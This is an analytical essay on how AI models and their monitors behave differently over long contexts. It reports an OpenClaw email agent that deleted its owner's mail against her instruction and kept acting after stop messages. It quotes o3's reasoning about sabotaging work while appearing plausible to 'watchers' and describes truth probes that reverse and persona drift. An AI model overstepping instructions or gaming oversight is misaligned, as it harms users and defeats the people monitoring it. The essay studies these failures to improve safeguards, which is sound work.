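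People using the ChatGPT app had no such choice in April 2025. The old version may also disappear before anyone can compare it with the new one. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, and existing conversations with it automatically continued on newer models.

Using a fixed model version keeps the weights the same, but the instructions may still change. The May 2025 change to Grok was to its prompt, so keeping the same model would not have prevented it. Using the API doesn't always avoid hidden instructions, because xAI's published prompts include text that its software adds before API users' prompts. Anthropic's updates to the prompt in its apps don't apply to its API, so an unchanged result from the API doesn't show that the app is unchanged.

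A user can save a set of test questions and ask them again from time to time. Suppose Ruth saves three ideas that she knows are bad. At the rates in the table, the old model would praise all three 0.8% of the time, and the flattering one 73% of the time. If all three were praised, her estimate of the probability that the model had changed would rise from 2% to about 65%. She also couldn't credit the praise to her own progress, because the ideas haven't changed.

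She should ask each question in a new chat with memory turned off, or earlier conversations could affect the answer. She should also ask several times, because the software picks words partly by chance and answers can differ even when nothing has changed. A big shift shows up quickly, but a small one takes many more answers to detect. If the model went from praising 20% of bad ideas to praising 30%, she would need about 290 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, which a company can easily collect but a shopkeeper can't. Testing in new chats would also miss a change that arises within a long conversation.

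The questions have to measure the right thing. OpenAI had far more tests than any user could assemble, but the flattering model did well on them because none was designed to catch flattery. Monitoring worked better a few weeks later, in June 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to its o4-mini model after less than a week. The company was already counting flagged content, and its automatic tools had detected a rise.

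Even a clear difference doesn't show what caused it. If answers to a saved mathematics problem had become worse in January 2026, the user couldn't have told whether OpenAI had replaced the model, rewritten its prompt or, as actually happened, cut its thinking time. Ruth doesn't need to know the cause to decide about her business. An independent check, such as a customer's or a competitor's opinion, would be better than any number of questions to ChatGPT.

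## An email agent that lost its owner's instruction

Ruth asks her saved questions in new chats, so they wouldn't reveal a change partway through a long task. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, reported what she believed was such a change. She was using OpenClaw, an open-source *agent*, software that lets a language model carry out a task by running commands, reading the results and choosing the next command. It ran on her Mac mini, and she messaged it from her phone.

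Yue had asked the agent to check an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to", but it began deleting mail anyway. One of its commands included the comment "Nuclear option" and a plan to trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a "keep list". At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked what was going on. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands, so she ran to the Mac mini and killed the processes there. Willison (2026) preserved her posts and a description of her screenshot.

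Yue said that her real inbox was so big that it triggered compaction, and that the resulting summary left out her instruction. No technical account confirms this. CoClaw's *Summer Yue and the Inbox Deletion That Made Approval Feel Fragile* notes that neither the session logs nor a post-mortem by OpenClaw's developers is public. VelvetShark, an OpenClaw maintainer, gives the same explanation in *OpenClaw Memory Masterclass* but offers no evidence from her session.

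When someone suggested to Yue that other standing instructions had told the agent to be proactive, she replied that she had deleted all of those she could find, might have missed one, and hadn't figured that part out, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that the agent was already archiving old mail from other accounts when she asked it to check "this inbox too". Another possibility, then, is that the model carried its permission to act over from the first job to the second.

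The evidence to decide between these explanations may still exist. OpenClaw saves both the full conversation and the summary on disk, according to *Compaction*, a page of its documentation. Anyone with access to Yue's files could check whether the summary included her instruction.

### From history to summary

Software measures a model's context window in *tokens*, the fragments of text that the model reads and writes. A token averages about three quarters of an English word. Before each step, the software sends the model the conversation so far, including the text of every email it has opened. When this history approaches the window's limit, the software has a model summarise it and replaces the older text with the summary. OpenClaw keeps roughly the last 20,000 tokens unchanged.

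Suppose Omar tells his agent, "Suggest which emails to delete, but don't delete anything until I say so." In this invented example, the software compacts the history at 100,000 tokens, and each email takes 400, including the agent's comments on it. The history reaches the limit after 230 emails.

| Contents of the context window | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions and descriptions of commands | 8,000 | 8,000 |
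| Omar's request | 40 | 0 |
| First 180 emails | 72,000 | 0 |
| Summary | 0 | 600 |
| Last 50 emails | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Total | 100,040 | 28,600 |

The summary reads, "Goal: clear old mail from the inbox. Reviewed 180 messages and found 120 to remove. Next: continue with the rest." It omits the prohibition and changes the task from suggesting what to clear to clearing it. The prohibition needed only about ten tokens, so lack of space doesn't explain the omission.

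Omar now writes "Keep going." This would mean that the agent should go on making suggestions if his original request were still in the window, but with only the summary there, it means that the agent should go on clearing mail. In the earlier notation, *x* is the same but *c* has changed, and this time the machine is the reader with the wrong context. Omar also misreads each progress report, because he assumes the agent is waiting for his approval.

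*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs Yue's case with an inbox of 460 emails, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and OpenClaw's summarising prompt. In 20 runs, the agent deleted nothing before compaction. The researchers then continued each run from its summary five times, with messages such as "Keep going." that never authorised deletion. The agent deleted mail in 30 of the 100 continuations.

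The prompt had a section for constraints and preferences, but only 5 of the 20 summaries included the instruction to wait. The agent deleted mail in 28 of the 75 continuations from summaries that omitted the instruction (37%) and in 2 of the 25 from summaries that included it (8%). These rates are rough because there were so few summaries, but they make Yue's explanation plausible. They can't establish that it is correct, since the model and settings she used are unknown.

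### Weeks of success on a small inbox

Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake". The same workflow had worked on a small test inbox for weeks, and she had become overconfident.

If Omar's test inbox held 40 emails, a run would use about 24,000 tokens, far below the 100,000 at which compaction starts. As long as he began each run in a new session, he could repeat the test every day for a year without triggering a summary. He therefore couldn't learn from his successes whether a summary would keep his prohibition.

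OpenClaw has a command, "/compact", that forces a summary at any time. Omar could have used it halfway through the test inbox, written "Keep going." and watched what happened to mail he didn't care about. Even that test would have been too easy. Wang and colleagues found that on one set of agent histories, the open models kept up to about 90% of constraints when the history was 10,000 tokens long, but 36% or less at 100,000. Omar could have run a better test by filling the inbox with junk mail until compaction started by itself.

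### The stop messages and the apology

Yue's messages that evening relied on shared context that the agent may have lost. She knew that the agent was supposed to wait, so to her "Do not do that" was a reminder of an agreement. A model whose summary made deletion the goal could have read it as an objection to only the latest command. A message such as "You may only suggest deletions" would have restored the missing rule.

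Compaction doesn't explain why "Stop don't do anything" failed, because that message makes sense without the earlier agreement. The model may not have received it in time. OpenSoul, apparently a spin-off of OpenClaw, has a copy of what seems to be earlier OpenClaw documentation. According to that copy, OpenClaw by default held messages that arrived during a run and delivered them together afterwards. The current default, described in OpenClaw's *Steering queue*, is to try to deliver them during the run. It is not known which setting Yue had.

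OpenClaw also halts the agent, without leaving the decision to the model, when a message matches one of its stop phrases. Commenters told Yue that a plain "stop" would have worked. OpenClaw (2026) added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the list in version 2026.2.24, released in test form within days of her post. The release notes don't mention her, but both phrases are in her screenshot. If they weren't on the list that evening, her most emphatic message may have waited in a queue with the others.

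According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, Yue later wrote to the agent that she had asked it not to act until she approved, and asked, "do you remember that?" It answered, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." Taken literally, the answer implies that the agent had the instruction all along, which contradicts Yue's explanation. But her message restated the instruction, so a model with no other trace of it could have given the same answer, and the reply doesn't show which account is correct.

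An open question such as "What did I tell you about deleting mail?" would have been more informative, provided the agent couldn't look up the answer in its saved files. The agent also wrote that it had saved a new rule in its memory requiring it to show a plan and get approval before acting. Yue could check that by opening the file. The agent then promised, "It won't happen again", but whether that held depended on the software loading the file and the model following the rule.

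### How often summaries lose a rule

Published measurements from 2026 of how many user constraints survive differ widely. Wang and colleagues found an average of 17% in their main tests. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, examined 44 real coding sessions and found that 81% of 269 constraints survived the next summary.

The two studies' different models and rules may explain part of the gap. Wang and colleagues mostly used small open models and inserted rules such as "Reply in bullet points only" at the start of long, unrelated histories. Salle and colleagues studied people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and those people's constraints often concerned the work itself. But the choice of rules can't account for the whole gap, because when Wang and colleagues tested 126 constraints that people had written in real software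 requests, no method kept more than 28.6%.

The 81% average also hides a difference relevant to Yue's case. Summaries lost 6.2% of the users' requirements for what to build, but 36.8% of their instructions about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue. The agent can also find traces of a requirement in the files it has produced, but no traces of a prohibition it has obeyed.

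Losses build up because each new summary is based on the last. In another test, agents had to recreate a program under three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary omitted about one rule, and the tenth omitted about two. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.5 rules per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.7. Agents in these runs had started cheating before the first compaction, so the lost rules can't have caused them to start.

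More frequent compaction did not measurably change the task scores of the two models with the largest context windows. A developer who checks only whether the agent finishes its work could therefore conclude that compaction is harmless.

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested whether agents still follow a rule after their context is summarized. Each of seven models received a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, and later a request that would break it. None of them broke the rule while it was in view, but after one compaction they broke it in 30% of runs. Among 81 runs examined more closely, none of the 18 whose summaries kept the rule ended in a violation, compared with 40% of the other 63.

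Chen also had some models continue from other models' summaries. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of runs when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. An agent that behaves well in tests can therefore become unreliable if its developers use a different model to write the summaries. Compliance fell far more for local rules than for general safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number, which models often follow without being told. "Wait until I tell you" is a local rule, since deleting old newsletters is normally helpful.

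### Keeping the rule, or not depending on it

The simplest remedy is to keep standing instructions outside the text that gets summarised. Chen's software put the exact wording of the rule back after every compaction, which took about 47 tokens. Violations fell to zero, and the agents still completed 99% of the actions that the rules allowed. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each of the user's messages and add any lasting constraint to a separate list, which the software attached to the summary. The lists contained more than 90% of the constraints.

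Some products already do part of this. OpenClaw reloads certain files from disk, including AGENTS.md and MEMORY.md, so a rule in one of them survives compaction if the file is short enough to load in full. Users have to know that an instruction typed in the chat is less durable than the same sentence in one of those files. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Claude Code reloads a project's main instruction file, but rules tied to particular folders return only when the agent next touches a matching file. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that one of them, Mistral Vibe, restores the user's earlier messages after compaction.

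An agent can also disobey a rule that is in its context window. When Wang and colleagues repeated the instruction to wait in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted mail in 13 of 100 continuations. Chen's failure rate was zero, perhaps because Chen's runs ended with a single request, whereas the email agent kept working from a summary that could describe deletion as its task.

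Having the agent restate its instructions as it works leaves fresh copies in the recent text. In the software requests that Wang and colleagues studied, some agents did this unprompted. Simply keeping the last five turns then preserved 17.5% of the constraints, compared with at most 0.4% of the rules that the researchers had inserted. Restating the instructions also lets the owner check them. If Yue's agent had been required to list its current limits before each batch of emails, she could have noticed that "wait for approval" was missing before it deleted anything. But she would have had to read the list, and a correct list would not have guaranteed correct behaviour. In one of the failures after a reminder, the agent asked for confirmation and called the delete command at the same time, then deleted eight emails.

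Software that blocks deletion until the owner approves is safer than an instruction in the prompt, because it doesn't depend on what is in the model's context window. As VelvetShark puts it, "Prompts aren't enforcement." The block has to cover every way the agent can delete mail. Yue's agent was running terminal commands, so a confirmation step on a "delete email" button would have made no difference. Since the agent's job was only to make suggestions, a login that could read mail but not delete it would have been enough.

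OpenClaw could already require approval for commands, but Yue's configuration isn't public. An owner who must confirm 500 deletions one by one will soon stop reading the requests, and an owner who approves them as a batch depends on an accurate description of the batch. The release that added the new stop phrases also fixed cases in which the text shown for approval could differ from the command that would run. Before the fix, an owner could have read such a request carefully and still approved a different command.

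## A truth probe that reversed during a conversation

Omar's email agent began deleting mail because his instruction had dropped out of its context window. Text that stays in the window can also cause problems. After a long conversation about the spiritual power of chakras (energy centres in the body, according to some Indian religious traditions), a model may answer questions about chakras differently from how it did at the start. Its internal activity may change too, which can mislead researchers who use a probe to check whether the model is treating a statement as true.

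*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a truth probe for Gemma 3, an open model from the researchers' employer, Google DeepMind. The probe cleanly separated true answers from false ones when there was no earlier conversation, but a few messages into some conversations, it scored true answers as false and false answers as true.

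### Building the probe

The researchers began with general yes-or-no questions, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" They had a language model rewrite each question to have the opposite answer, so that "yes" was correct as often as "no". Otherwise the probe could have done well just by detecting the word "no".

They gave Gemma each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", as if it had already answered. While Gemma processed the answer, they recorded its activity at each *layer*, one of the successive stages of calculation in the network. This activity is a long list of numbers, *h*. The probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, together with a constant:

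φ = *w* · *h* + *b*

Training adjusts the weights *w* and the constant *b* so that factual answers get a positive score and false ones a negative score. A score of 2 corresponds to an 88% probability that the answer is factual, and a score of −2 to 12%. Lampinen and colleagues trained the probe on 90% of the general questions and tested it on the rest.

They summarised its performance with a *margin score*. For each question, they subtracted the false answer's score from the factual answer's score, then added up the differences:

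margin = Σ [φ(question, factual answer) − φ(question, false answer)]

Here are two questions with invented scores, before and after a conversation in which the chatbot calls itself a god.

| Question | Answer | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are you a computer program? | Yes (factual) | 3.0 | −0.5 |
| Are you a computer program? | No | −1.0 | 1.5 |
| Are you a god? | No (factual) | 2.5 | −1.5 |
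| Are you a god? | Yes | −2.0 | 1.0 |

Before the conversation, the differences are 4.0 and 4.5, so the margin is 8.5. Afterwards they are −2.0 and −2.5, so the margin is −4.5. This clearly negative margin means that the probe still separates factual answers from false ones, but with the labels swapped. A margin near zero would mean that it no longer separated them. In the earlier notation, a positive score is the same *x* before and after the conversation, but it first indicates a factual answer and later a false one.

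### Opposite day

The first test was a children's game in three exchanges. The user told Gemma that it was opposite day and that Gemma should reverse all its answers. The scripted reply was itself reversed, saying that it was not opposite day and that Gemma would not reverse anything. The user then asked two questions, and the answers to both were reversed. One answer was that the Earth is larger than the sun.

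Lampinen and colleagues scored answers to general science questions that they had kept out of the training. After the instruction alone, factual and false answers were much harder to tell apart. After the examples, false answers scored as more factual than the factual ones. The scores from a probe for ethical and unethical answers also reversed. The researchers got similar, though noisier, results with Qwen3 14B, a model from another company.

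Normally the factual answer is also the one Gemma is supposed to give, so a probe trained only on normal questions could learn to detect either truth or the expected answer. The opposite-day game separated the two, and the probe reversed because it followed the expected answer. Lampinen and colleagues therefore retrained it on normal and opposite-day versions of the general questions together, with labels that followed the truth in both. They also chose a layer where the probe worked on general questions, both in the game and in the conversations they planned to test. If the probe then failed on another subject in those conversations, the failure would be hard to attribute to their length alone.

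### Consciousness and chakras

One of these conversations came from earlier research and was about whether a chatbot is conscious. A language model drafted the other, in which a chatbot describes the power of chakras and eventually declares itself a god. Gemma wrote neither conversation, but the researchers put its name into the scripts and replayed them as though it had produced the chatbot's lines. They scored questions at several points during the replays.

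The retrained probe kept working on general facts throughout, but its margin fell below zero in both conversations on questions about the subject under discussion. The opposite-day training had made little difference, since the original probe reversed in much the same way. The scores also reversed when the researchers held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, keeping the user's messages as close to the script as they could.

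The table shows how often Gemma's own answers were right. These percentages measure its behaviour, not the accuracy of the probe.

| Questions | No earlier conversation | After opposite day | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| What kind of system the model is | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | |
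| Chakras | 77.8% | | | 0% |

After the chakras conversation, Gemma got every chakra question wrong. Guessing would have gotten about half of them right, so Gemma was consistently choosing the false answer. The fall on consciousness is less clear. The percentages fit a set of 22 questions, with 19 right before the conversation and 8 after it, and someone guessing would get 8 or fewer right about one time in seven. The right answers are also debatable. Lampinen and colleagues count it as factual when a model denies having conscious experiences, which some philosophers would dispute. They included chakras partly because the answers to those questions are less ambiguous.

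A tester could easily miss this. Suppose she adds 100 questions to the end of the chakras conversation, 95 on general facts and 5 on chakras. At the rates in the table, Gemma's overall score would be about 90%, compared with 98% without the conversation. The drop looks slight, but every answer about chakras, the subject the user cares about, is wrong. If she tests the probe only on general facts, she will find that it works and may trust it on chakras, where its scores have reversed.

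Even a modest chance of reversal makes a probe much less useful. Suppose a probe gives a positive score to 95% of true statements and 5% of false ones, so that a positive score is 19 times as likely for a true statement. If there is a one-in-five chance that the conversation has reversed it, the ratio becomes

(0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05) / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.95) = 0.77 / 0.23

or about 3.3. At an even chance the score is worth nothing. A tester who knew that the probe had reversed could swap the labels and get the full 19 back, so most of the damage comes from not knowing.

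She could find out by scoring some chakra questions with known answers at the same point in the conversation. If she doesn't know the answers, she can score the same question with and without the conversation. The conversation doesn't change the facts about chakras, so if the score reverses, at least one of the two scores is wrong. This comparison wouldn't work for a question such as "Is the user a nurse?", because the conversation may have supplied the answer.

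### Pushing in the wrong direction

Some researchers also use such directions to control a model. In *steering*, they add a multiple of a direction to the model's internal activity while it runs. If the direction corresponds to telling the truth, this might make the model more truthful.

Lampinen and colleagues tried steering with a different set of directions. From Gemma's activity just before it answered, they found the direction that best predicted whether the correct answer was "yes". With no earlier conversation, pushing along this direction made Gemma answer "yes" more often, as intended. After the chakras conversation, the same push made Gemma answer "no" more often. After the consciousness conversation, the push still worked roughly as intended, so someone who tested only that case would have wrongly concluded that it was safe in long conversations.

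The experiment shows that it is risky to choose a direction in short tests and apply it everywhere. It doesn't establish that the property the probe measures influences what Gemma writes, because the steering used activity from before the answer and the probe used activity from after it.

The reversals don't depend on one way of training a probe. Contrast-Consistent Search, which needs no labels and looks for a direction in which "yes" and "no" are consistently opposites, often did worse than chance after a conversation, even on general facts. The reversals were somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-weight version of Gemma than in the 27-billion-weight version used for the main tests, and the 4-billion-weight version changed little. Larger models may adapt more to a conversation, or the smallest may be worse at following one.

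These results come from a handful of conversations, because each one needs its own set of questions. Most were scripted, and some were deliberately extreme. Lampinen and colleagues haven't identified the mechanism, and can't rule out that asking a question changes the activity they want to measure. Their experiments show that a truth probe can reverse, but not how often this would happen in ordinary use.

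### Role-play or belief

Lampinen and colleagues think that Gemma's activity changes to suit the role it is playing. Their best evidence is a scripted argument in which one copy of a language model insists that it is conscious and another copy denies it. When they replayed the argument with Gemma in both parts, the margin swung back and forth as the speaker changed. We would expect these swings if Gemma were playing each role in turn, but not if the margin reflected a settled belief.

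Explicit fiction changed the scores far less than the conversations did. In these tests, the model wrote a story at the user's request before the researchers asked their questions. A story about a civilisation living inside the sun hardly changed the scores, and one about a language model called Gemma becoming conscious changed them somewhat more. Strange claims in the context window are therefore not enough by themselves to change the scores greatly. It seems to matter whether the model has been making the claims in its own voice.

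A change of role could also undo part of the shift. The researchers added an exchange to the chakras conversation in which the user says it was an evaluation and asks for a review, and the model criticises its earlier replies. The margin on chakras moved substantially back towards the correct answers but stayed below zero. The margin on general facts unexpectedly fell, although Gemma still got 94.8% of them right.

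Lampinen and colleagues also point out that scripted and live conversations gave similar results. This is weaker evidence, because Gemma computes its internal activity from the text in its context window, whoever wrote it. If Gemma had a belief that depended on that text, the results would also be similar.

Stalnaker's distinction between accepting something for the purpose of a conversation and believing it suggests a more specific version of the role-play account. In a short exchange about sound in space, what the speakers accept is also what is true, so a probe trained on such exchanges could have learned to detect either. In the chakras conversation, what the speakers accept differs from what is true. A question asked after a story has ended isn't part of it, which would explain why fiction had so little effect. The experiments don't test this account directly, but one can find it plausible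 without attributing beliefs to Gemma.

The two interpretations suggest different remedies. If Gemma is playing a role, a monitor might recover the truth by interrupting the role, as the evaluation exchange partly did. If the conversation has changed whatever Gemma has in place of beliefs, the monitor would have to ask in a new chat. A new chat starts from the original state under either interpretation, because the weights don't change during a conversation. Whatever the cause, someone who reads the original probe without knowing about the reversal will draw the wrong conclusion from its score.

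### Opinions that change with the conversation

Users can see a model's opinions, though most never see a probe's score. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how these opinions change. They asked each model for its position on a question, gave it something to do, and asked again. They also gave it a task in which its choice of software tool implied a position, so they could compare its actions with its statements.

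GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases after ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and safety questions, and in as many as 72.7% when the other model used persuasion techniques. Reading had a smaller effect. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its stated positions on political issues after being given political texts of up to 80,000 words. GPT-5 changed only 1.7% after doing its own research on the web, which suggests that random variation between answers explains little of its larger shifts.

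Geng and colleagues treat these changes as a sign of unreliability. Some may have been improvements, since a good argument about a moral dilemma should have some influence on an opinion. The risk is that a user will assume the model's opinion is independent of the preceding conversation, when late in a long chat it may depend on which side the chat has been presenting.

A model's stated view doesn't always show how it will act. In the debates, Claude Sonnet 4 changed its statements in 24.9% of cases but its actions in 40.0%. GPT-5 changed its statements more often than its actions, which changed in 40.6% of cases. In persuasion tests of different lengths, statements changed early, while actions kept changing as the conversation got longer. Geng and colleagues did not examine the models' internal representations, and they note that neither statements nor actions have to match them.

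The saved questions that Ruth used to detect a new version of ChatGPT can help here too. She can ask one of them in both the old chat and a new one on the same day. If the answers differ, she can look through the old chat for a fact that justifies the difference.

### Drift from the assistant's character

Developers train a chatbot to write as one character, a helpful assistant. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for that character in the internal activity of three open models. They had each model answer 240 questions as each of 275 characters, such as a consultant, a jester or a ghost, and averaged its activity for each character. They subtracted the average over all the characters from the model's activity in its normal state. The result is a direction, the Assistant Axis, and a model's position along it indicates how closely the model keeps to the assistant's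 character.

Coding and practical questions kept the models near the assistant's end, while conversations with emotionally vulnerable users or about the model's own nature moved them away from it. When the researchers pushed a model far from the assistant's end, its writing often became mystical and theatrical, and resembled the chatbot's in the chakras script. In one test, Llama 3.3 70B drifted away from the assistant's end while talking with a simulated user in distress, and eventually encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts.

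Lu and colleagues reduced such behaviour with *activation capping*. If the model's position on the axis leaves its normal range, the software moves it back to the edge of that range. This cut the rate of harmful or bizarre replies without making the models less capable.

The Assistant Axis is also a fixed direction found in short exchanges, so Lampinen's results are a reason to be careful with it. In the Llama conversation, however, moving the activity back along the axis changed the replies in the expected way, which is evidence that the axis still meant roughly what it had meant in training. Researchers would need to repeat that check in other kinds of conversation, because Lampinen's steering worked after one conversation and backfired after another.

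The chatbot's name and fluent style stay the same while it drifts, so a user who began by asking for practical advice may go on reading its replies as those of a careful assistant. Unlike the changes to ChatGPT and Grok in spring 2025, this drift requires no action by the company, so no release note could have warned the user.

### A second opinion made from the first

The most serious cases involve people whose false beliefs grow stronger in long conversations with a chatbot. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) describes a feedback loop in which a user expresses a suspicion and the chatbot, trained on human approval, supports it. The user then writes with more conviction. Her messages and the chatbot's replies stay in the context window and make further support more likely.

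To test the idea, the researchers simulated 300 conversations about a worrying event at work. One copy of GPT-4o-mini played users with different degrees of paranoia, and another played the chatbot. Over ten turns, paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. No humans took part, and the researchers had instructed the chatbot to play one of six characters, some of which reinforced paranoia. The simulation therefore provides some evidence of how GPT-4o-mini responds to paranoid text, but very little evidence of what would happen to a human user.

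Evidence about real people comes mainly from press reports and clinics. Two of the researchers, both psychiatrists, had seen similar patterns in patients with emerging psychosis or mania. It is hard to tell from such cases whether the chatbot caused the illness, made it worse or only gave an ill person something to talk to. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) points out that nobody knows what condition most of the people in the reported cases had.

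It also criticises the comparison with *folie à deux*, an old diagnosis in which a person with psychosis passes delusions on to a close companion who isn't psychotic. A chatbot has no psychosis to pass on. The objection to the name is fair, but the feedback loop doesn't require the chatbot to be ill. When Dohnány and colleagues write that a chatbot has a "belief" or "delusion", they mean only that it can play someone who has one, which is close to Lampinen's account of Gemma.

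Habits that work with people make the loop harder to notice. A friend's certainty is some evidence that she has good reasons, but a chatbot can sound equally certain whether it is right or wrong. A friend also knows things she didn't learn from the conversation, whereas after weeks of messages about a neighbour's supposed plot, the chatbot's agreement may come largely from the user's own account. The user takes that agreement as a second opinion, much as the officers of the *Royal Majesty* took several displays fed by one receiver as confirming each other.

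A new chat would remove the old messages but not the chatbot's tendency to agree, and the user would probably describe the plot in the same words. Talking to someone who knows the neighbour would be a better check, but Dohnány and colleagues argue that the people at greatest risk are often isolated and may use a chatbot to avoid difficult conversations with others.

### Translating internal activity into text

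A description in words might reveal more of the context than a probe's single number. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool, built at Anthropic, that produces such descriptions. It uses two modified copies of the model being studied. The first copy describes a piece of the model's internal activity in words, and the second tries to reproduce that activity from the description alone. Reinforcement learning rewards the first copy for descriptions that allow a close reproduction.

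The researchers measure success by

1 − (reconstruction error / error from always guessing the average activity)

so a perfect reproduction scores 1 and guessing the average scores 0. Their finished tools reached 0.6 to 0.8. The score applies to the numbers, not to the individual sentences, and a description with a good score can still contain false statements.

One test used a couplet whose first line ends with a man grabbing a carrot. At the end of that line, before Claude Opus 4.6 had written the second, the tool's description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and had the second copy turn both versions back into numbers. They then steered Claude with the difference between the two sets of numbers. About half the time the rhyme changed accordingly, usually to "mouse" or "house". The description evidently reflected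 something Claude was using to plan the rhyme. But the same description quoted a line about wearing a white jacket, which appeared nowhere in the text.

A false statement about the model's reasoning is much harder to catch than an invented quotation, which anyone can check against the text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) advises reading the tool's descriptions for themes and confirming them by other methods. The descriptions can still help an investigator. In one exercise, researchers gave a model a hidden motive and asked an automated auditor to find it. The auditor succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with the tool and in less than 3% without it. The tool needs a lot of computation because it writes hundreds of tokens for every piece of activity it describes, so Anthropic considered it impractical for monitoring a model throughout training.

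By December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team had made practical uses of this kind a priority. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the team has turned from trying to explain neural networks completely to research that could improve safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better at this than earlier Claude models. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that inspect a model's internal activity.

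Simpler tools than the translator can also read internal activity. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect, in real time, when a model is cheating to get a high score. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) improved a "lens" that reads out the concepts a model is representing, using one fixed calculation for each layer. Such tools need much less computation than one that writes a paragraph about every token. Users should test them in long conversations, with questions about the conversation's topic, before relying on them there.

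A translator might have done better than the probe on Gemma after the chakras conversation. A description such as "a chatbot speaking as a god" would have given the reader reason to doubt a high factuality score. But the reader would then depend on the translator's words keeping their ordinary meaning. The reconstruction score can't guarantee this, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the two copies together. If both copies came to use "rabbit" for something else, the score would be just as high.

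To prevent this, the researchers first train both copies on ordinary summaries of text and later penalise the first copy for moving too far from normal language. Without such measures, reinforcement learning can change how a model uses words, as it did in the reasoning traces of OpenAI's o3.

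## OpenAI's o3: reasoning whose words changed meaning in training

o3 is a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. Users never saw its full reasoning traces, but OpenAI shared them with Apollo Research, an organisation that looks for early signs of AI models secretly pursuing goals of their own. Researchers at the two organisations compared traces from different stages of o3's training, and found that some everyday words had come to refer to different things.

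Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) describe the comparison in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*. It follows up a 2025 paper by Schoen and colleagues, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, and focuses on a period of reinforcement learning meant to improve o3's abilities, before o3 had any safety training.

In tabletop games, players "metagame" when they use knowledge from outside the game to decide what their characters do. A player might have her knight refuse wine because she knows the friend running the game likes to use poison. Schoen and Nitishinskaya define *metagaming* in a model as reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario it has been given. For example, a model told to fix a program may consider what hidden tests somebody could run afterwards and whether they would catch a shortcut.

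The model's guess about the oversight can be wrong. It may recognize a test of its alignment but conclude that the test rewards obedience when the testers wanted a refusal. The model also doesn't have to decide whether it is in training, in a test or in real use. Schoen and Nitishinskaya consider metagaming harmless in itself and useful for scoring well on many kinds of task, but a model would also need it to get around oversight.

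### Strange words and ordinary ones

Some of o3's wording is plainly odd. In *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought*, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn (2025) quotes a trace containing the words "vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade". "Disclaim" turns up in similar runs. These passages make no sense under a normal reading, so the reader can tell that they need a different one. Researchers can also find such words automatically by comparing word frequencies in the traces with those in web text from 2017, before language models wrote much of it. On science questions, "marinade" was 8,344 times as frequent in o3's traces as in ordinary human writing.

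Readers got no such warning from "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator". Early in training, a "scoreboard" or "watcher" might be part of the task, such as something that checks the answer. Later, these words increasingly referred to whoever or whatever would judge the model from outside. In one trace that 1a3orn quotes, o3 considers sabotaging its work with poor predictions, then adds, "But we also want to appear plausible to watchers". 1a3orn takes the watchers to be people who might read the trace.

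In the notation used earlier, the word *x* stays the same while training changes the right *c*. Comparing word frequencies can't detect this, because frequency measures how often a word occurs, not what it refers to. OpenAI says that finding these terms took extensive manual review. The researchers then measured, at successive points in training, how often "reward", "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" referred to something outside the scenario. The words became more common, and a growing share of their uses had the outside meaning.

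A fixed word list would have given the wrong numbers. Suppose a monitor searches 1,000 traces for "watchers" (the figures are invented). Early in training, 10 traces contain the word, and 2 of them use it to mean outside oversight. Late in training, 60 contain it, and 48 use it that way. The word has become six times as common, but this kind of metagaming has increased 24 times. A researcher who checked the early traces by hand and assumed that one use in five would always be metagaming would estimate 12 late cases, a quarter of the true number.

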